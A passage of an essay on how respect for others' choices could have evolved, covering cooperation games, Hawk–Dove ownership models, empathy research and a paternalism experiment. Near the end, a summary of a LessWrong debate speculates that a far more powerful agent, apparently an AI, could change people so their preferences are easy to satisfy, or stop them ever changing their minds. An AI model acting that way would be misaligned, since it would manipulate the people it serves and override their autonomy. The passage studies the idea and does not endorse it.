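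Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated these five treatments in person with 550 participants. People contributed about 70% of their income when everything was equal, when only productivity differed, or when the more productive player was richer. They contributed about 55% when the less productive player was richer. Hauser and colleagues had described cooperation as quickly breaking down in that case, but in the new experiment contributions held fairly steady over the rounds. So the condition for full cooperation predicted which pairs would do worst, but people still contributed a good deal even when that condition wasn't met.

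Wang and colleagues also ran a version with 554 people in which the pot paid a fixed reward if it reached a target and nothing otherwise. Unequal incomes lowered the total payoff in this version, regardless of who was more productive. Players could split the contributions in many ways and still reach the target, and a rich player may think both should give the same amount while a poor one thinks both should give the same fraction of their income. Inequality can therefore damage cooperation even when both players want to cooperate, because they disagree about how much each owes.

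The best distribution of income also depends on its purpose. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, compared the distribution that keeps full cooperation possible at the lowest w with the one that produces the most wealth. By their formulas, if two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and are almost certain to meet again, the more productive one should hold 69% of the income under the first distribution and 93% under the second. In one simulation with three players, the group earned most when the least productive player had no income. He still received a third of the pot, because the rules divide it equally, but, a little like Hume's creatures under a kind master, he would have had nothing to withhold if the others had changed the rules.

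In these models a rich player can refuse to contribute, but he can't take his partner's income or control how it's spent. The models show how well the threat of withholding help works between people with unequal means. If one person can also use force, the weaker one probably has less leverage than the models suggest.

### Leaving instead of hitting back

Tit-for-tat players can't switch partners. Baumard and colleagues call this partner control and contrast it with partner choice, where people can leave. One of their examples is a cleaner fish that eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheats by eating their mucus. The larger fish then swims off to another cleaner. It doesn't need to punish the first one, which loses a customer by cheating.

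A strong man has less power to impose unfair terms on a partner who can leave. Suppose he and a weaker man can bring home ten kilos of meat together, and the weaker man can get one kilo alone. If they have only each other, the strong man can refuse to hunt for less than eight, and the weaker man is still better off with two kilos than with one. Baumard and colleagues point out that very unfair terms can be stable in this situation, and that a power struggle is likely to decide them. But if other men would hunt with the weaker man and give him five kilos for the same work, he will turn down less than five. The strong man could also get five elsewhere, so he won't accept less either. They split the meat evenly because they have equal opportunities outside the partnership, even though one is stronger.

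Deference to a partner's choices can be one of the terms of a partnership. Where people dislike being overruled, a man who hides spears has to offer them something extra or hunt alone. It is enough for the weaker man that some neighbours would like to hunt with him, even if none would fight for him as Smith's indignant neighbours do.

This protection works only if he can leave and other people want him as a partner. A strong man who can drag him back controls his alternatives by force. Baumard and colleagues expect partners to share in proportion to effort and talent, so someone with little to contribute has poor alternatives and can expect poor terms. They cite fieldwork among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who move away from disputes so readily that camps are always changing. Among the Chenchu of India, a man usually had only two or three other groups he could join, and a notoriously difficult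 man might find that none of them would keep him for long. Having so few alternatives restrains a bully, but it also makes it harder for an unpopular victim to leave.

In newer models, freedom to leave also has drawbacks. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, find that it limits how well partners can discipline each other, since a cheater who faces retaliation can leave and start again with someone new. In the model of Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, people who can easily replace their partners give more help that others can see, but less of the anonymous help that would keep a partner alive and well, because they have less stake in any one partner. The hunter's friend had a reason to hide the spear because he had a stake in the hunter's survival,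 so partner choice may increase respect for the hunter's decisions partly by making his friends care less whether he comes back. This is only a guess, because Barclay models help rather than interference.

The mechanisms may also work together. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* argues that tit-for-tat led many researchers to look for an extreme form of reciprocity, with immediate retaliation and no choice of partner. Animals in long relationships may respond only partly to a partner's failures, have some stake in that partner's survival, and shift gradually towards more helpful partners.

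Guala (2013), in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, objects that partner choice explains fairness among small groups of foragers and in large modern democracies, but not the long period of inequality between them. He thinks bargaining power explains both the fairness and the inequality, with fair societies as a special case. This is a good objection if Baumard and colleagues are claiming that humans evolved one fixed standard of fairness. It is weaker against the claim that people get fair terms where they can leave, since people in very unequal societies may have had nowhere better to go. But if norms follow bargaining power that closely, respect for other people's choices should weaken as those people lose their alternatives.

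Baumard and colleagues argue that it might not weaken at once. Like Gauthier, they think that people can partly tell who is sincere and prefer sincere partners. In a study they describe, 122 secondary school students guessed better than chance how generously their classmates had behaved in an anonymous game. Suppose Bob respects other people's interests only when he benefits from it, and Ann does so because she thinks it is right. Bob can lose his reputation if he is wrong even once about who is watching, so the easiest way for him to seem like Ann may be to become like her. Someone like Ann might leave a spear alone even if its owner could never find out who took it.

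### Someone who has no use for partners

Someone who gains nothing from anyone else has none of these incentives. The condition for restraint can also be written as wb ≥ c, and for him b is zero, so however often he meets the others, the condition holds only if he gives up nothing by holding back. He may then leave them alone out of indifference, but any small advantage would be enough to change his mind. He would lose nothing if they left, although leaving would still protect them if they could get out of his reach. A bad reputation wouldn't trouble him either, because its penalty is losing partners.

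If he is also kind, restraint is harder for him, because he has to watch the hunter take the risk and gets nothing in return. A disposition like Ann's, inherited from ancestors who needed partners, might still hold him back. But if his descendants didn't need partners either, partner choice would no longer favour those who had that disposition.

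## Why animals and people give way to owners: contest models from 1973

Someone who doesn't need other people as partners may still leave their belongings alone if taking them would mean a fight. Biologists have modelled this kind of restraint since 1973, mostly to explain how animals compete for food, mates and territory. The models also challenge Hobbes's view that people would leave one another's goods alone only if they all feared a common power. Birds, spiders and salamanders have no rulers, yet in many species owners defend what they hold and intruders withdraw.

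### Hawks, doves and owners

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so often settle contests without serious injury. They looked at what each animal gained for itself, whereas many biologists then thought that animals held back for the good of the species. Their 1973 paper reported a computer simulation of five strategies and concluded that "retaliator" was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A retaliator starts with harmless displays and fights dangerously only if its opponent does. Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew, seem to have inspired the idea. Critics soon questioned the simulation's numbers. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that it is not strictly correct to credit the 1973 paper with the Hawk–Dove game, as people often do. That game, which Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker used in 1976 to study owners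 and intruders, is simpler than the simulation and easy to check by hand.

Two animals want a prize worth V. A hawk fights for it. A dove displays, but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two doves share the prize. Two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

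| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so neither strategy is an ESS. The two do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C, here 40%. Each animal then gets 1.2 on average. If nobody fought, each would get 2 on average. The difference of 0.8 is due to injuries.

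Now suppose that one animal always reaches the prize first, that both can see which one did, and that each is the owner half the time. An animal that plays the bourgeois strategy fights if it is the owner and gives way if it is the intruder. In a population where everyone else does this, the average payoffs are:

- bourgeois: 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2;
- dove: 2 as owner, because it shares with an intruder that would have left, and 0 as intruder, an average of 1;
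- hawk: 4 as owner and −3 as intruder, an average of 0.5.

The bourgeois strategy is therefore an ESS. It can also spread from rarity in the population with 40% hawks. A bourgeois animal there earns the same 1.2 as the others, but it earns 2 against another bourgeois animal, which is more than any other strategy earns against one.

The owner in this game is no stronger than the intruder and has done nothing to deserve the prize. Being first matters only because both animals can see who came first and use that to avoid a fight. The economist Robert Sugden saw that Hume had described much the same convention in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, as Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) recount in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*. Hume writes that it is in his own interest to "leave another in the possession of his goods", provided the other man does the same for him. Nobody has to make a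 promise or appoint a ruler. Once most people follow the convention, anyone who breaks it gets a fight he would rather avoid, which is enough to enforce it among equals.

### What a stronger intruder risks

Fights between people are rarely even. Let q be the intruder's chance of beating an owner who defends himself. By attacking he expects to gain qV and to lose (1 − q)C, so attacking pays when

qV > (1 − q)C, which simplifies to **q > C/(V + C)**.

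With V = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/14, or about 0.71. A hunter who would win only three fights in ten with his neighbour can therefore keep his spear, so rough equality can include a large difference in strength. But a neighbour who would win eight fights in ten gains 1.2 on average by attacking, and one who can't lose gains the full 4 and would attack for any prize, however small. Humans have this advantage over Hume's weak creatures.

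The threshold also depends on the stakes. It falls to 0.2 if the intruder would lose only 1 from an injury, or if he would still lose 10 but is so hungry that the prize is worth 40 to him. In either case, he would attack even if he expected to lose most of the time. Animals with little to lose do behave like this. Leimar and McNamara cite newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because only one of them can inherit the colony. They conclude that how dangerous an animal's fights become depends more on how much later reproduction it stands to lose than on any threat of retaliation.

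A weak owner may not fight back. Against an intruder who wins eight times in ten, an owner who fights gets an average payoff of −7.2, compared with 0 if he hands over the spear. If both men know the odds, the strong one gets the spear without a struggle. Many animals learn the odds before they fight. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, then push with their antlers, and the longer contests tend to be between well-matched animals. A camp where strong men take whatever they like could therefore be as peaceful as one where everyone respects other people's property.

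The basic game leaves out one defence that a weak man has, which is that he may be sure to lose and still hurt the winner. If an intruder always wins but suffers harm k on average, he gains V − k, so he stays away when k is larger than V. Hobbes had this in mind when he said that the weakest could kill the strongest by a secret plot. But if people respect others only to avoid harm in a fight, they stop respecting those who can neither win nor do any damage.

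### Why owners win and intruders don't

The model has an awkward feature. Suppose that everyone follows the reverse rule, so that owners give way and intruders fight. This convention avoids injuries just as well, and an animal that breaks it does just as badly. The average payoffs are:

| Strategy of a rare newcomer | Where owners win | Where intruders win |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | −0.5 |
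| Reverse rule | −0.5 | 2 |
| Dove | 1 | 1 |
| Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers in which 84 species followed the bourgeois rule and one followed the reverse. If only the basic game mattered, about half of all species should follow the reverse rule, so something outside the game must favour owners.

One suggestion is that the reverse rule makes ownership worthless. Whoever takes a territory becomes its owner and has to hand it to the next arrival, so nobody keeps it long enough to benefit. The biologists Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons discuss this explanation and several others in *The Evolution of Respect for Property* (2015). A year earlier, they had shown that this turnover does not always rule out the reverse rule. Other explanations drop the assumption that owner and intruder differ only in who came first. Owners may be better fighters, which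 could be how they became owners. They may also have more to lose. An animal that has learned where the food is and come to terms with its neighbours would have to do that again elsewhere, while an intruder has to do it wherever it settles.

Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, starts from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one already has it. An owner with this tendency loses more by giving something up than an intruder would gain by taking it. He therefore fights harder, and a rule that favours owners becomes more likely. Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, try to explain how the tendency itself could have evolved. In their model the owner and the intruder each put effort into a struggle, e₁ and e₂, and the owner keeps the share

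s₁ = βe₁ / (βe₁ + e₂).

The number β is at least 1 and measures the advantage of already holding the thing, since an owner can hide or eat it. If effort is equally hard for both men, each puts in effort in proportion to how much he values the prize. An owner who values it at 6 keeps 60% against an intruder who values it at 4 when β is 1 and possession gives no advantage, and 75% when β is 2. Eswaran and Neary find that when possession gives an advantage, natural selection makes owners value things more than intruders do.

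They argue that a mere convention can't explain how angry people get when someone takes their things, but people also get angry when conventions are broken. The theory does help explain why people resent interference at all, which reciprocity left open. People may resent it because ancestors who felt strongly about what they held were better at keeping it.

The same theory implies that weak creatures could eventually lose the feeling over generations. Eswaran and Neary write that "what cannot be enforced is not likely to be claimed", because a hopeless claim wastes energy or risks a beating. If Hume's creatures had lived under human command for long enough, selection might have left them with little resentment.

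### Why an owner would carry out the threat

Bourgeois intruders stay away because owners fight. But once an evenly matched intruder has attacked, the owner gets −3 by fighting and 0 by giving up, so it is unclear why he would fight. In two more recent models, he has a reason to fight because other people are watching or will remember.

*Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models intruders who steal food from an owner, who may fight back. If thieves know nothing about individual owners, fighting benefits an owner only when the food it saves outweighs the harm from the fight. If thieves can tell which owners are aggressive, being more aggressive can benefit an owner even when fighting saves no food, because it deters thieves. Suppose a thief always takes 2 units of food, and each fight harms the owner as much as losing 1 more unit. If the owner fights half the time and thieves steal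 from him in half of his encounters, he loses an average of 1.25 units per encounter. If he fights 60% of the time and thieves therefore steal in only 45% of encounters, he loses 1.17.

Thieves also benefit from caution as long as some owners are more aggressive than others. More cautious thieves then favour more aggressive owners, and ownership can persist even if owners are bad at defending. Hinsch and Komdeur note that this applies to things that a thief can take in part, not to a struggle for a whole territory. They also assume that the owner is the one who defends, so their model explains why owners benefit from defending but not why conventions that let the intruder win are rare.

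Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, model a passer-by who can take a resource or respect the owner's possession of it. If he takes it, the owner can yield or fight, and a fight leaves both worse off. With a prize of 4 and an expected loss of 3 in a fight, as in the Hawk–Dove example, the passer-by does better on average by taking the resource if the owner fights back less than 4/7 of the time, about 57%. He can give up a small amount of his payoff to learn what the owner did the last time someone took from him.

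No single state with successful deterrence is an ESS in this model. If every owner is tough, nobody gains by checking owners' reputations, and if nobody ever takes anything, owners can lose the will to fight without anyone noticing. Yet when Berger and De Silva let people keep adjusting to what others were doing, most populations ended up respecting owners, provided that the loss from checking was small compared with the loss from fighting. People who checked reputations made toughness worthwhile, then died out, leaving a population in which nearly everyone respected owners without checking. As a set, these states survive small disturbances, though none is stable by itself. This is one way calculation could have been replaced by a habit of not taking things.

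More information made matters worse. If passers-by could learn exactly how often an owner fought, owners came to fight just often enough to deter them. All owners then looked alike, so checking was no longer worth the fee, and eventually passers-by always took and owners always yielded. This result depends heavily on how people in the model learn, and it would be rash to expect it in a small camp where people can learn about owners through gossip. For the weak, the more important assumption is that a fight is the worst outcome for the person who starts it, because a reputation for toughness doesn't deter someone who would gain from a fight.

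### What butterflies and students did

The best-known evidence that animals follow an ownership convention came from the speckled wood butterfly. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In Wytham Woods near Oxford, N. B. Davies netted the owner of a patch and released him once another male had moved in. The newcomer won every time, after a brief encounter. Econlib (2013) quotes Gintis's account, in which contests lasted about ten times as long when two males had both come to "own" the same patch. These results are consistent with butterflies settling disputes by who was there first and fighting when that is unclear.

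Later work did not confirm it. Leimar and McNamara report that when an owner left his patch for a while and another male moved in, the old owner typically won it back after a contest in the air. In a large outdoor cage, a male that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer and was more likely to win. Leimar and McNamara think owners in general win mainly because they are stronger or more motivated. If so, most of the 84 species provide little evidence about pure convention and better fit the theories of Gintis and of Eswaran and Neary, in which the owner wins because it wants the thing more.

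Fabbri and colleagues ran the game with people. They recruited 474 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome, and put them in groups of six for 30 rounds, with a new random pairing in each round. At stake were 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both players in a pair chose hawk, each lost 25. If both chose dove, each got 15. If only one chose hawk, he got all 50. The instructions never mentioned property or possession. What varied was how the two players differed before they chose:

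| Treatment | What one player had before the choice | How he got it |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | the 50 tokens | at random |
| Treasure Trove | the 50 tokens | by finding a hidden code first |
| Labor | the 50 tokens | by doing more of a tedious task |
| Lucky Red | a colour label | at random |
| Master Red | a colour label | by finding a hidden code first |

In theory, a randomly assigned colour works as well as possession for avoiding fights, and either convention could emerge. But the random colour hardly helped, and only one of the Lucky Red groups settled on a clear pattern. In the other four treatments, the player who held the tokens or had won the label chose hawk more often than his opponent. No group settled on a rule that possessors should give way. Possessors defended their tokens most often when they had worked for them.

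Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession is a better basis for coordination than other differences, but their results suggest that earning matters at least as much. Pairs followed the bourgeois pattern more often when one player had earned only a colour than when one had received the tokens by luck. This is hard to explain if owners win only because they arrived first, and it suggests that people also respond to whether someone deserves a thing. However, the participants had grown up under property law, and the researchers accept that the experiment can't separate what people inherit from what they learn. It also doesn't test the threshold, because no player was stronger than another. Outside the laboratory, dominant monkeys sometimes leave food with a weaker owner, which the simple threshold would not predict.

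### Whose meat is it?

Hunters often don't keep their kills, which we would not expect if humans had inherited a plain rule that the first possessor keeps what he has. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, gives the example of the Netsilik of the Arctic, who cut a seal into 14 portions and pass 12 of them to a network of partners chosen in childhood. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the owner of the first arrow to hit an animal distributes the meat. Because hunters trade arrows, that owner may not have been on the hunt. People seldom share small foods they gather for themselves outside the immediate family.

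Hartley models these differences with people who demand food from others, people who get food and resist such demands, and people who get food and hand it over when someone demands it. Getting the food costs c, a fight costs f, the food is worth v, and a demander beats a resister with probability P. People go on keeping what they find as long as

f + c < (1 − P)v.

If food is worth 10, getting it subtracts 2 and fighting over it subtracts 1, this holds until demanders win 70% of fights. Here too, people can keep their food only if they aren't too weak. Above 70%, it can still be worthwhile to produce food and hand it over if people get enough in return, such as protection or a share of the next kill.

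In this model, a camp sharing a seal and a chief collecting tribute are the same equilibrium. Hartley distinguishes them by the social conditions described alongside the model. Hunters with deadly weapons have good reason to avoid fights, while in settled societies powerful families win most of them. The difference matters greatly for respect because the chief's subjects may have to obey him in other things too. Yee (2003), who extends a model of animal territories to human ownership, cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's view that norms of communal sharing, private rights and dominance evolved. Whitman (2024), in *Hierarchy and the Hunt for Prey*, argues that dominance, not territoriality, largely governed early human property as anthropologists reconstruct it. If he is right, a butterfly defending its patch of sunlight is a poor model for the first human owners.

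These cases also show that control over things is different from control over one's own decisions. A hunter may have no say in who eats his seal but still decide for himself whether to hunt.

### From spears to decisions

Some features of the contest models fit a person's body and time better than they fit a spear. People rarely disagree about who holds a body. The holder's advantage, β in Eswaran and Neary's model, should also be large, because a thief can walk away with a spear, but a man who wants to direct another man's legs has to threaten him or keep watching him. People may well care more about how they spend their own day than their neighbours do, which gives them a reason to resist harder. Alan Grafen pointed out in 1987 that animals which never get to own anything have no reason to keep respecting owners. But everyone has a body and some plans, so a rule that each person manages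 his own offers something to everyone who could otherwise defend theirs.

This is all inference, because neither the butterflies nor the students had a decision to defend. The explanation also works less well for decisions that affect other people. If the hunter has children to feed, his wife may think the trip up the hill is partly hers to decide. Two people who both believe a decision is theirs are like the two butterflies with one patch of sunlight, and the models predict a long quarrel.

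Giving way to an owner also doesn't require recognising a right. In *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, Hodgson (2015) objects that Gintis's model explains possession, or control of a thing, which Gintis calls "property". Hodgson reserves that word for rights that a legal authority acknowledges and enforces. His definition would leave people without a state with no property, but one can distinguish possession from a right without accepting it. In the Hawk–Dove game, an intruder leaves the spear because its owner would fight for it. He doesn't have to think that the owner has a claim to it, so he can take it without guilt once the owner is too old to fight.

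The models also assume that the intruder wants the prize for himself, but a friend who hides the hunter's spear wants the hunter to come home safely. His concern can be counted as part of V, which makes him more likely to interfere. If he values avoiding injury at 10 and keeping the hunter off the hill at 4, he steps in only if his chance of winning the struggle is above 71%. If he values keeping the hunter off the hill at 30, a chance of just over 25% is enough. Concern would also make him reluctant to hurt the hunter, which makes a fight worse for him, but he can avoid the fight by taking the spear while the hunter is asleep. The prospect of the hunter's anger in the morning might still stop him, because people do retaliate against those who make their decisions for them.

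## Empathy and theory of mind: the rival account from 1978

The hunter's friend might leave the spear alone because he fears the hunter's anger, or because he imagines the hunter waking up to find it gone and doesn't want that for him. According to the empathy account, respect for autonomy grew out of reactions like the second. They require an ability to work out what another person wants and a reason to care about it, and psychologists at first studied these separately.

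In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, then let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose the solution, and they took this as evidence that she knew what the person was trying to do. But she might instead have learned which objects go together. Even if she did understand, knowing what someone wants is as useful for cheating them as for helping them.

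Batson's experiments tested why people help. Psychologists had long assumed, as Batson and Shaw (1991) write in *Evidence for Altruism*, that people help others only because it ultimately benefits themselves. For instance, a person might help someone who is suffering just to end the unpleasantness of watching. Batson separated this motive from concern for the sufferer by letting some participants leave. Someone who only wants relief can get it by leaving, but leaving doesn't help the person who is suffering.

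In the first experiment of *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 college women watched another student apparently receive electric shocks, and could then offer to take the remaining shocks. The researchers varied how much empathy the women felt, and whether those who declined would have to keep watching. Women who felt little empathy helped less when they could easily leave. Those who felt a lot helped about as readily either way, as Batson expected if they wanted the shocks to stop for the other student's sake. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments that use this logic.

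Leaving the room doesn't free anyone from guilt, so the design rules out only one selfish motive. It also provides little evidence about respect. The student presumably wanted the shocks to stop, so nobody had to choose between her wishes and her welfare.

### From an infant's cry to an adult's wishes

De Waal, like Batson, traces empathic concern to parental care. A mammal that ignored her cold or hungry infant would probably lose it, so selection favoured mothers who found their infants' distress hard to bear. De Waal thinks apes and humans later gained some understanding of what was causing another's distress, which let them fit their help to the situation.

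A mother can learn from her infant's cry that it needs something, but an infant has few plans for her to respect. If concern for others began this way, an adult's wishes would at first have mattered as further evidence of what he needed. A helper who thought those wishes were a poor guide to his needs would have had no reason to follow them. To explain respect for autonomy, the empathy account needs a mechanism that leads people to respond to wishes themselves.

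Kaj Sotala (2023) proposes a hypothesis primarily about human psychology in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that he wrote partly to suggest that kind AI might be easier to build than many people fear. A person mentally simulates someone else, using what he knows about her or about people in general, to predict what she would want. This much is theory of mind. He also finds the thought of her getting it pleasant in itself, so he wants it to happen even if he gains nothing else.

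Sotala has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He doesn't much care about the dolls, but he is happy when she gets a new one because he can predict how much she will enjoy it. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know, so that he could go by her new wishes.

Sotala thinks people needed the first two steps anyway, because they can't coordinate without predicting one another. Two people carrying a table across a room usually take the ends that minimize their total walking, without discussing it. They do what they would have agreed to if they had bargained. If one is a despot and the other his servant, the despot takes the end nearest to him and the servant walks further. They may hate each other, but each still has to predict what the other will do. In Sotala's view, kindness adds only the pleasure of the last step. His example also shows that prediction by itself does little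 for the servant, because what the two men would agree to depends on which of them has the power.

The hypothesis comes closer to respect for autonomy than Batson's concern does. Sotala describes a deeply monogamous person who would find any other life a violation of something sacred, but who wants a non-monogamous friend to stay non-monogamous because it suits the friend and makes them happy. He admits that jealousy or insecurity can suppress this desire, and that people still want to override some choices that upset them.

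### Understanding without caring

Several commenters objected that understanding others doesn't lead to caring about them. One said that most narcissists know perfectly well how others feel, and another suggested that psychopaths may use this knowledge to deceive people. Sotala had claimed that caring takes only a small addition to understanding, not that it follows automatically. When a commenter said that an AI was unlikely to have this addition, Sotala asked why it should be hard to build.

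Another commenter replied that making the small addition is the whole difficulty. By the same reasoning, an AI that understands the word "helpfulness" would need only a small addition to value being helpful. Sotala answered that valuing what others want probably has a simpler and more natural description than any particular concept such as helpfulness, but he didn't know what combination of mind and reward would produce it. He suggested that it evolved because it was easy to evolve. Ease can't be the whole explanation, because an easy change that harmed those who had it would not have spread.

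A commenter who liked the hypothesis thought the brain might use much the same machinery to represent its own pleasure and other people's. The thought of someone else's pleasure would then be pleasant without any extra mechanism. Another commenter suggested that the brain might learn to tell the two apart, just as a man who loves horror films can't get as scared by *Alien* on the eighth viewing as he once did. The first commenter agreed that people partly learn to do this, but thought the shared machinery would remain the default because it takes less effort and usually predicts others well.

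The research on psychopathy and autism that Singer reviews also suggests that people can understand others without sharing their feelings, or share their feelings without understanding them. If respect for autonomy needed both abilities, people in either group should show less of it. A man with psychopathy wouldn't care what the hunter wanted, and an autistic friend might misjudge it.

The prediction about autism looks doubtful. The hunter has already said where he is going, so the friend doesn't have to read his mind to leave the spear alone. Someone who finds other people hard to read might even be more willing to take them at their word.

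These comparisons are limited evidence, because people with a diagnosis differ from others in more than one ability. People may also reach the same understanding in different ways. Sotala suggests that some autistic people understand others better than most people do, because they had to work out explicitly what others grasp by intuition. A test of whether people recognise or share a feeling also doesn't measure whether they let others make their own decisions.

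### Kindness among equals

In an objection to Sotala that is closer to the bargaining account, a commenter argued that kindness comes easily to agents of similar strength, because agents with many different values will then all behave kindly. But a much more powerful agent that wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible could change people until their preferences were easy to satisfy. If it cared only about the preferences they have now, it might never let them change their minds.

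Sotala replied that a truly nice agent would take into account that people often want their preferences to keep developing. He asked readers to imagine the kindest and wisest person they knew becoming superintelligent and losing any drives that had evolved for exploiting power. He thought it at least plausible that this person would stay kind. But he limited his conclusion to an agent that had "started out at a similar power level" to everyone else, or that at least simulates agents who did. This comes close to requiring rough equality, although the equality can be in the past.

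Sotala also disagreed with a commenter about why power corrupts people. He thinks that being powerful triggers drives that evolved for exploiting power. The commenter saw no need for such drives. In the commenter's theory, children begin with short-sighted impulses and learn to care about others through many small trades, in which each side comes to value some of what the other wants. This learning stops once someone no longer gains by cooperating. Someone who only pretended to care on the way to power will then behave childishly, while someone who really came to care will go on caring.

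Both men offered only familiar examples, such as bosses so unpleasant that they become worse at their jobs. Still, the commenter's theory shows that bargaining could produce empathy within a single childhood, not only over many generations.

### Would the friend leave the spear?

Suppose the hunter's friend has everything Sotala describes. He simulates the hunter as he is tonight and predicts that the hunter wants to climb the hill. He also simulates the hunter a month from now, lying in his hut with a broken leg and wishing someone had stopped him. Both are predictions of what the hunter would want, and the mechanism contains no rule for choosing between them.

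Sotala acknowledges part of this problem. He says people may feel comfortable overriding a young child or a mentally ill person because they assume the person's future self would be grateful, and he thinks such judgments depend strongly on culture. But a friend can make the same assumption about any adult who seems to be making a mistake.

The friend will leave the spear if the hunter badly wants to decide for himself and the simulation includes that wish. So empathy, like reciprocity, protects a choice only if people already mind being overruled. Even then, the friend would weigh the hunter's wish to decide against his wish to avoid breaking a leg, whereas respect for autonomy leaves that weighing to the hunter.

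Someone who could predict people perfectly might not need to let them choose. One of Sotala's commenters imagined giving cats artificial mice that can't feel anything and that cats can't tell from real ones. The cats would get the hunt they want, but the commenter thought they would feel somewhat deceived if they reflected on it more fully. A friend might similarly arrange whatever he expected the hunter to choose, without asking him.

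Real people are much worse at predicting what others want. They often start from what they would want themselves, as Smith thought, and may then give help that suits them rather than the person they are helping.

### Giving strangers the choices you would make

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied what people do with power over a stranger's options. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "Choice Architects". They saw menus of three payments for a future participant, the "Chooser", and decided which ones to make available. An option that paid more on the day always paid less in total. The architects removed options from one of the menus as follows:

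| Option | Paid that day | Paid six months later | Architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

The architects had to leave at least one option, but their own pay didn't depend on what they removed. They could give advice without removing anything, by writing the Chooser a message or marking an option with a warning. Removing an option also couldn't spare the Chooser the struggle of resisting temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

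Across the four main menus, architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time. About 45% of architects removed options in a way that set a minimum level of patience, and 38% never removed anything. Those who imposed stricter limits believed more strongly that the limits helped. Ambuehl and colleagues also let each architect raise another Chooser's payment by €1 at no cost, and 86% did so. These well-meaning architects were no less likely than the group as a whole to remove the least patient option.

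Architects who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on Choosers, which Ambuehl and colleagues call ideals-projective paternalism. They acted as if their own ideals were right for the Chooser. If they had been trying to save Choosers from mistakes they made themselves, the least patient architects should have imposed the most patience. The lure of immediate money doesn't explain why architects imposed patience either, because they imposed slightly more when even the earlier payments were a week away.

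Architects also wrongly expected Choosers to choose much as they themselves would. Patient Architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to stop Choosers about equally often. The strictest Architects therefore seem to have underestimated how often they were taking away something a Chooser wanted.

Even so, they took some account of Choosers' feelings, imposing substantially more patience on those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content. This fits a simulation in which helpers use information about the other person when they have any and otherwise rely on their own values.

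The experiment involved small sums and did not measure empathic concern, so it can't show how architects would have treated someone they felt for or knew well. It does show that people will overrule a stranger for his own good when they could advise him instead. But the 38% who never removed an option had nothing to fear from Choosers either, although some of them may not have cared what the Choosers did.

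### When understanding others makes reciprocity work

Theory of mind can also serve exchange. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a simulated player that works out what kind of partner it has and values that partner's payoff accordingly. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. If Bob is such a player and Alice is his only partner, he values an outcome at

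U = R(Bob) + B × R(Alice),

where R is a player's payoff and B is the probability, in Bob's view, that Alice values outcomes by the same rule. If Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3, he does it when 3B is greater than 1, so B must be above 1/3. The threshold is c/b, as it was for tit-for-tat. There it applied to the chance of meeting again, but here it applies to Bob's confidence in Alice.

Bob starts with B at 1/2. He gives a probability of 1/4 to Alice being selfish and 1/4 to her being an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. Suppose people do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. If Alice refuses to help at their first meeting, B falls to 1/6 and Bob stops helping her.

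If Bob has accidentally refused Alice first, her refusal means something different. He can work out that a reciprocator in her place would now distrust him and refuse, while an altruist would probably have helped anyway. Her refusal therefore makes altruism less likely and raises B to about 0.64, so he helps her next time. That brings her confidence in him back up to 1/2 and ends the quarrel, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have gone on retaliating.

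Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let more successful types of player spread through populations of ten. Every interaction had its own costs, benefits and options, so players couldn't rely on a fixed response. When mistakes were rare, reciprocators became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. They also did well among players who never met twice but could watch one another, unless players misperceived others' actions 7.5% of the time or more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators usually outcompeted tit-for-tat and other simple strategies. Cooperation among the simple strategies broke down when mistakes exceeded 10%, but reciprocators still won at two to three times that rate.

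Reciprocators value their partner's payoff directly, and they spread because this concern helps them cooperate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation might also explain why theory of mind evolved. But the concern is narrow. If Bob became certain that Alice was an unconditional altruist, he would give her payoff no weight, because she doesn't share his rule.

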